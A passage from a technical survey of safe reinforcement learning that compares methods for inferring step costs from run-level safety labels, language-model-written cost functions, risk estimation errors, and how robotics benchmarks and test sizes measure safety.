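RLSF requires a known cost limit. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) assume that the algorithm is given neither the limit nor the cost, only a label for each run showing whether its total cost stayed within the limit. Their method, TraCeS, trains a network to estimate, after every step, the probability that the run so far is safe. The step's score is the new estimate divided by the previous one.

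Suppose the estimates over four steps are 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.44. The scores are then 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the third step gets most of the blame. Multiplying the scores gives the final probability, 0.44. TraCeS takes the negative logarithm of each score to get costs that can be added, here about 0.02, 0, 0.69 and 0.11. The network also keeps a summary of the run so far, because a step that is harmless early on may push the run over the limit after earlier violations.

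The step costs in a run add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the run is safe, so their total is not the original cost. TraCeS keeps the average total below $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$. Without discounting, this ensures that at least 90% of runs are safe if the network's probabilities are correct. The limit also rules out some policies that would meet that target. For example, if 95% of a policy's runs have a probability of 1 of being safe and the rest have a probability of 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, but the average cost is 0.23, which is above the limit.

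Low and Kumar compared TraCeS with RLSF and with a Lagrangian PPO that knew both the cost and the limit. The limit was 25, and the results are averages over eight training runs:

| Task | Lagrangian PPO: reward | Cost | RLSF: reward | Cost | TraCeS: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, simple robot | 46.6 | 21.5 | 41.9 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 16.2 |
| Circle, car | 18.3 | 23.5 | 14.3 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
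| Ant | 3,313 | 14.4 | 2,221 | 5.8 | 2,885 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,469 | 0.5 | 2,373 | 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 29.1 | 1,578 | 20.4 | 1,611 | 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 10.3 | 2,798 | 0.3 | 2,211 | 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in these tasks and in six others. But on HalfCheetah, it had more than ten times as many violations as the method that was given the cost, and earned less reward. A run with 24 violations gets the same label as a run with none, so the labels don't train the agent to avoid those violations. Low and Kumar found that the blame assigned by the network peaked just after the total passed 25. If a violation should never happen, the evaluator has to label a run unsafe after the first one.

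#### Costs that add up to the original

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses labels of that stricter kind, and its step costs do add up to each run's original cost, which leaves the undiscounted constraint unchanged. This holds however bad the network's predictions are, because a correction at the last step removes any error in the total. If the network predicts a 0.8 probability of violation for a run that ends safely, the step costs add up to 0.8 before the correction, and a correction of −0.8 at the last step brings the total to 0. The costs assigned to earlier steps may still mislead the critic.

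In TraCeS, the same mistake would add $-\log 0.2\approx 1.6$ to the run's cost, and nothing would remove it. The correction needs the true label of every run. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* has these labels because it trains on a fixed set of labelled recordings, but TraCeS also has to score new, unlabelled runs.

The network can get the total right and still assign costs to the wrong steps. It learns which steps tend to come before violations, and those steps may not be the cause. If drivers usually brake just before a collision, the network may assign a cost to braking.

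The roughly fivefold reduction in violations was also measured on selected policies. For each method, the researchers trained three policies at each of five cost limits and reported the one with the fewest violations in 1,000 test episodes. The comparison is fair because the selection was the same for every method, but a designer who trains one policy at one limit may see more violations.

### Who gives the labels

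Chirra and colleagues argue that people find yes-or-no labels more natural to give than numbers, and that people's numerical ratings are less consistent. For the second claim they cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. They did not test it themselves, because a script gave all the feedback in their experiments.

Scripts also produced the labels for TraCeS and for redistributed costs. They calculated each label from the true cost, which the methods are designed to do without. On the highway task, for example, the script marked a violation whenever the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can recover a hidden rule from perfectly consistent labels. A person would label less consistently, reacting late, missing some violations, and perhaps changing their mind about what counts as a risky overtake.

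The closest experiment to a test with human errors used the same highway task. The researchers moved the marked violation by up to 15 steps, or flipped 20% of the labels at random. Violations increased less with redistributed costs than with the original flag or the classifier. Random flips are milder than human errors, though, because a person who doesn't recognise a particular danger will miss it every time.

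The amount of labelling is also a practical problem. TraCeS used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task in the eight benchmark tasks for which Low and Kumar's main results give counts. At one minute per run, a person would need about 67 hours to label 4,000 runs. RLSF reduces the work by selecting only runs with enough unfamiliar states for labelling. In one comparison, this produced better results with about 1,950 queries than selecting at random or by the classifier's uncertainty did with 2,000.

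### Cost functions written by a language model

A language model can write a graded cost from a description of the task, before the agent has failed even once. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, give the model such a description, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model writes several cost functions, and the researchers add some rough ones of their own.
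2. A program removes those with syntax errors, and a person rejects any that contradict the requirement.
3. The program trains an agent with each remaining function and scores the results with a formula that the language model also wrote.
4. It combines the functions into a weighted sum, giving more weight to those with better scores, and shows the best sum so far to the model, which writes a new set.

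They tested this on a single Safety Gym task, in which a simple robot had to reach a goal past hazards, using three random seeds. Plain PPO entered hazards 0.22 times per episode. With the generated costs, the rate was between 0 and 0.039, depending on the scoring formula and on how long the agents trained before scoring. The best version had no hazard entries and always reached the goal, but training took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO. Another version also scored its agents late but used a different scoring formula, and it reached the goal in only 87% of episodes. So the language model can make mistakes in the score as well as in the cost.

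The hazards never moved, which made the task easier for a written cost function. It could do well by marking the right places on the map, but it would then fail if someone rearranged the room. One advantage over a neural network is that a person can read the function and see what it penalises. But if the cost starts to rise only when this robot is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, neither a syntax check nor a quick review would reveal the problem.

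### Estimates that are too low or too high

When an agent acts on an underestimate of risk, it eventually fails, and the failure gives the critic data to correct the estimate. Suppose the agent blocks every action with an estimated risk above 10%. If an action has a true risk of 30% but an estimate of 5%, the agent keeps taking it and fails after about three attempts on average. A failure in a simulator does little harm, but on a real robot the correction may come too late.

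An overestimate can last indefinitely. If an agent avoids an action because it estimates the risk at 15% when the true risk is 2%, it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Zhang and Guo's early stopping has this weakness. It ends the episode before the agent takes an action whose predicted risk exceeds 0.9, so the agent never observes what would have happened. The estimate can improve only through what the network learns from similar states.

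Bad luck early in training can cause such an overestimate. Suppose an action has a true risk of 5%, and the agent estimates it by dividing the number of failures by the number of attempts. A failure on any of the first nine attempts puts the estimate above the 10% limit, and the agent never tries the action again. About 37% of agents ($1-0.95^9$) would therefore give up an action that is well within the limit. A network can spread the same mistake to similar actions that the agent has never tried.

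Very high estimates also hide differences between actions. If the true risks of two actions are 2% and 30% but the critic estimates them at 95% and 97%, a threshold blocks both, and a penalty based on the estimates barely favors the safer one. Raising every estimate by the same amount would preserve the difference, but a probability can't exceed 1, so large increases leave the estimates close together.

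The harm from an overestimate depends on how the number is used. If the number triggers a recovery policy, an overestimate causes an unnecessary interruption. If it is used in a penalty with a weight of 15, an overestimate can cancel all the reward for a step. RLSF lost reward this way on a task in which a car had to drive in a circle. It earned 9.4 and broke the constraint on 0.54% of steps, while the best run that knew the true cost earned 14.3 and broke it on 0.84%. Chirra and colleagues traced the loss to the classifier's bias and raised the cost limit by a constant to compensate. Larger constants gave better results, but safety is guaranteed only if the constant is no larger than the bias, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true cost.

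## What safety tests should count

Testing a robot's finished policy requires a cost, whatever cost the robot trained on. Researchers usually take the test cost from a benchmark, a shared set of simulated tasks that applies the same costs to every algorithm. The cost of a given event can differ between benchmarks.

### How benchmarks turn events into costs

In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, the cost at each step is 0 or 1 by default. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reprints the code that does this. The simulator calculates a number for each kind of danger, then replaces every number above 0 with a 1 if a setting called "constrain indicator" is on. The appendix by He and colleagues gives the hazard cost as the depth of entry, but if they left this setting on, their robots incurred a cost of 1 at any depth.

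Safety-Gymnasium extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Some of its costs are clearly flags. The Circle task adds a cost of 1 for each step outside a boundary, and the velocity tasks add 1 for each step above a speed limit. (The paper's main text describes the velocity cost as the speed itself, but the results fit a flag, since robots trained without any constraint had average total costs of up to 981 in episodes of 1,000 steps.) For hazards, Ji and colleagues specify only that a robot incurs a cost when it enters one, so readers have to check the documentation or code to find out whether the cost depends on how far in the robot goes.

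*CRAX* has five types of constraint and gives a formula for each:

| Constraint | Cost at each step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A fixed amount for touching a solid obstacle or being inside a square zone; an amount that rises towards the centre of a round zone | Binary or graded |
| Speed | A fixed amount above the limit (an optional version grows with the excess) | Binary by default |
| Height | An amount that grows with the height above the limit | Graded |
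| Limb contact | A fixed amount for each restricted foot on the floor | Binary |
| Boundary | A fixed amount outside the permitted area | Binary |

In a round zone of radius $r$, the cost is proportional to $1-x/r$, where $x$ is the distance to the centre. The hardest version of the goal-reaching task mixes round and square zones. A robot just inside the edge incurs the full cost in a square zone but almost none in a round one. In a path-walking task, the benchmark squares the depth term, so a robot that grazes the edge of a hazard incurs even less cost.

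Yet a policy counts as safe in every *CRAX* task if its average total cost is below 25. If all the weights are 1, a total of 25 could come from 25 steps above the speed limit, 50 steps halfway into a round zone, or 100 steps with one foot halfway into a hazard on the path. Costs from different hazards also add up, so touching two obstacles at once incurs twice the cost of touching one, whereas under Safety Gym's default the cost is the same.

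A flag doesn't have to mark a failure, either. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a robot hand incurs a cost of 1 whenever a certain finger joint turns more than 10 degrees, although the joint can turn 20 degrees in either direction. A table of "violations" may therefore mix collisions with breaches of posture and speed limits that aren't accidents.

### What a total leaves out

When the cost is a binary flag for contact with an obstacle, a total cost of 25 in an episode can mean 25 separate one-step touches or one contact that lasts 25 steps. The metric *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* distinguishes the two. It takes the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode and averages it over episodes. The result is 1 if every episode contains 25 separate touches, and 25 if every episode contains one long contact.

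This metric has blind spots of its own, as four kinds of behaviour show:

| Behaviour | Average total | Average longest run | Episodes without cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 separate one-step contacts in every episode | 25 | 1 | 0% |
| One 25-step contact in every episode | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| One one-step contact in every episode | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| One 1,000-step contact in one episode out of 100 | 10 | 10 | 99% |

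The longest run is the same for 25 touches as for a single touch. Averaging also hides the 1,000-step contact, which scores better than a 25-step contact in every episode. The robot that touches something briefly in every episode has the lowest total, while the robot that once got stuck has by far the most clean episodes. If any contact could injure someone, the robot that got stuck is the safest of the four. If brief contact is harmless but a stalled motor burns out, the robot with one brief touch per episode is safer.

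Published averages also don't show how violations were spread over time. On the Circle task with Safety-Gymnasium's simplest robot, Ji and colleagues report an average cost of 23.3 for Lagrangian PPO, within their limit of 25. The robot may have crossed the boundary for a step or two on every lap, or left it once and stayed out for a while.

With a depth-based cost, the same total can come from different numbers of unsafe steps. In a round *CRAX* zone, 25 steps at the centre add the same cost as 100 steps a quarter of the way from the edge to the centre.

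### The dispute over severity

A test that counts only failures is easy to specify because the designer has to define what must not happen but doesn't have to rate how bad each instance is. For this reason, Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends restricting costs to flags for whether an event has occurred.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue for a stricter standard. They accept a positive cost limit for things like battery use or wear, but not where any cost means a catastrophe. They also tested existing algorithms with the limit raised from 0 to 15. On the easier tasks, the robots became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

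Ji and colleagues object that Safety Gym's default cost doesn't reflect how serious a violation is. A robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying, although the second outcome is worse.

Failure flags and severity scores both set an exchange rate between harms. A flag treats every contact as equally bad, while a score requires someone to decide how many nudges are as bad as one smashed vase. The usual objection to severity scores is that a bad choice of rate can make the more dangerous policy look safer, as the graded total did for policy B.

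Both objections are to adding results into a single total, which a test doesn't have to do. It can report, for example, 40 collisions in 1,000 episodes, three of them above one metre per second. The count still shows how many failures occurred, and readers concerned about damage can see the worst cases. This doesn't settle how to treat near misses, where nothing has failed.

### How many clean episodes are enough

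The best argument for counting near misses is that failures eventually become too rare to count. Suppose a policy fails in one episode out of 1,000. The probability that it gets through $N$ independent episodes without failing is $0.999^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a test needs enough clean episodes to make this probability 5% or less:

$$0.999^N\le 0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

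Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 test episodes without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate. If one failure occurs during testing, the total rises to about 4,700 episodes. A good policy can also fail this test by chance, since one that fails only once in 10,000 episodes on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

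Most published tests are much smaller. *CRAX* tests each final policy for 128 episodes. Zero failures would rule out failure rates above about 2.3%, but not a rate of 1%. There is little reason to stop at 128 episodes in simulation. The benchmark runs its goal-reaching task at up to about a million steps per second, and at that speed 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about three seconds. On a real robot, 3,000 one-minute episodes take 50 hours, and the count restarts whenever someone changes the policy.

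All these episodes test only one policy, so researchers have to repeat the training to test the algorithm that produced it. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average final score with two training runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three runs sometimes had similar scores by chance, which made their interval narrower than the one from 20 runs.

Near misses are tempting to count because they are much more common than collisions. Suppose a robot comes within ten centimetres of an obstacle in 40 out of 1,000 episodes but never touches one. If one near miss in 100 ends in a collision, the expected collision rate is 0.04% of episodes. From the absence of collisions alone, we could only conclude that the rate is below about 0.3%.

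The "one in 100" figure is hard to estimate because it requires data that contains collisions, perhaps from earlier versions of the policy, and it may change as the policy does. In the replays in *SafeExplorer*, the same recovery policy failed after about 9% of warnings with one main policy and about 30% with another, so using one policy's rate for the other would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

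Some near misses don't predict failures, such as those of a slow robot in a narrow doorway. A robot can also fail without a recorded near miss. If its laser can't detect glass, it will drive into a glass door while its readings show a clear path. Near misses are useful for finding problems before a collision happens, but a low number of them isn't evidence of a low failure rate until someone has checked that the two are related for that robot and that kind of policy.

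The count also depends on the threshold the designer chooses. *Co2PO* (2026), a method for training several agents together, records a "hazard event" whenever a step's cost exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold can lower the number of events without changing what any agent does.

### Scoring a policy by its clean episodes

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO to aim for zero cost while still learning the task. CPO's recovery step lowers the cost as much as it can, but SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to earn reward.

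At each update, it calculates the step that would raise reward most and the step that would lower cost most, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. The required reduction is 1.5, and a mix with a share $\mu$ of the cost step achieves it when

$$(1-\mu)\cdot 1+\mu\cdot(-2)=-1.5\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\mu\approx 0.83$$

With finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of this update provably converges to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost. The practical version uses estimates, so its guarantee is weaker.

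They scored the policies in four ways. Two were the usual average reward and average cost. They added the *safety probability*, which is the share of episodes with no cost at all, and the *safe reward*, which is the average reward after setting the reward of every episode with a violation to 0. These are some of their results, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Method | Reward | Cost | Clean episodes | Safe reward |
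|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% | 1.6 |
| Point Goal | Lagrangian TRPO | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 0.09 |
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 7.5 |
| Car Circle | Lagrangian PPO | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 7.5 |
| Swimmer Velocity | SB-TRPO | 49 | 0.87 | 98% | 48 |
| Swimmer Velocity | CUP | 38 | 0.14 | 90% | 34 |

On Point Goal, where a simple robot drives to goals past hazards, SB-TRPO and Lagrangian TRPO have almost the same average cost. But SB-TRPO had violations in 32% of episodes and Lagrangian TRPO in 21%. Dividing the average cost by these shares gives a cost per episode with a violation of roughly 56 for SB-TRPO and 81 for Lagrangian TRPO, so Lagrangian TRPO had fewer such episodes, but they were worse on average. Lagrangian TRPO also earned almost no reward.

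On Swimmer Velocity, CUP, another constrained algorithm, had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO but broke the speed limit in about five times as many episodes. In a typical episode with a violation, CUP was over the limit for only one or two steps, compared with around 40 for SB-TRPO. SB-TRPO's record would be much better if the danger were a collision, where one step is enough, but CUP's might be better if it were a motor overheating after half a minute at high speed.

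Lagrangian PPO on Car Circle would count as safe under a limit of 25, although one episode in seven contained a violation. The safe reward doesn't show this either. It is 7.5 for both methods because extra reward in the clean episodes made up for the zeros. On Point Goal, FOCOPS had a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO (2.2 against 1.6) despite an average cost of 88. Wagner and colleagues therefore compare safe rewards only among methods with at least 50% clean episodes, and their claim to the best results depends on that rule. When rewards are negative, setting a bad episode to 0 can also raise the score, which is why CPO's average on Point Goal rose from −1.5 to −1.3.

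The share of clean episodes also doesn't show that failures are rare. These figures come from the last 50 episodes of training, so even 50 clean episodes would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

*Co2PO* also sets reward to 0 when cost exceeds the limit, but for the whole policy instead of for single episodes. Its score is the average reward if the average cost is within the limit, and 0 if not. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 10 in every episode and has a cost of 0 in half of them and 40 in the rest. Its average cost is 20, so with a limit of 25 its score is 10, while its safe reward is 5. If the unsafe episodes had a cost of 52 instead, the average cost would be 26 and the score would drop to 0, but the safe reward would still be 5.

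### Failures during training

A good final policy may have caused many accidents during training. Whether they matter depends on where the robot learns. Wagner and colleagues deliberately leave them out because they assume that training takes place in simulation or somewhere equally harmless. For a robot that learns on a factory floor, the number of training accidents may be the most important measure. Hsu and colleagues counted failures during training for this reason, and Safety Gym's protocol includes the average cost over all of training alongside the final policy's reward and cost.

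*CRAX* measures how far a policy was over its limit $d$ during training. With $C(t)$ as the average cost per episode after $t$ steps of training, from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(C(t)-d,\ 0\right)dt$$

If a policy's cost is 50 for the first half of training and 0 afterwards, with a limit of 25, the score is 0.5. On a task in which a humanoid had to walk without exceeding a speed limit, all four constrained methods in this comparison ended within the cost limit, but P3O had exceeded it by more than 25 on average during training. P3O also learned fastest overall, so a table of final results would show its advantage but not how far it exceeded the limit during training.

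This score ignores every cost below the cost limit, so a policy that breaks the speed limit on 24 steps in every episode throughout training gets a perfect 0. In two other tasks, none of the four exceeded the cost limit, and even plain PPO, which ignores cost, ended within it. A "safe" result in those tasks reflects how loose the limit is more than how safe the algorithm is.
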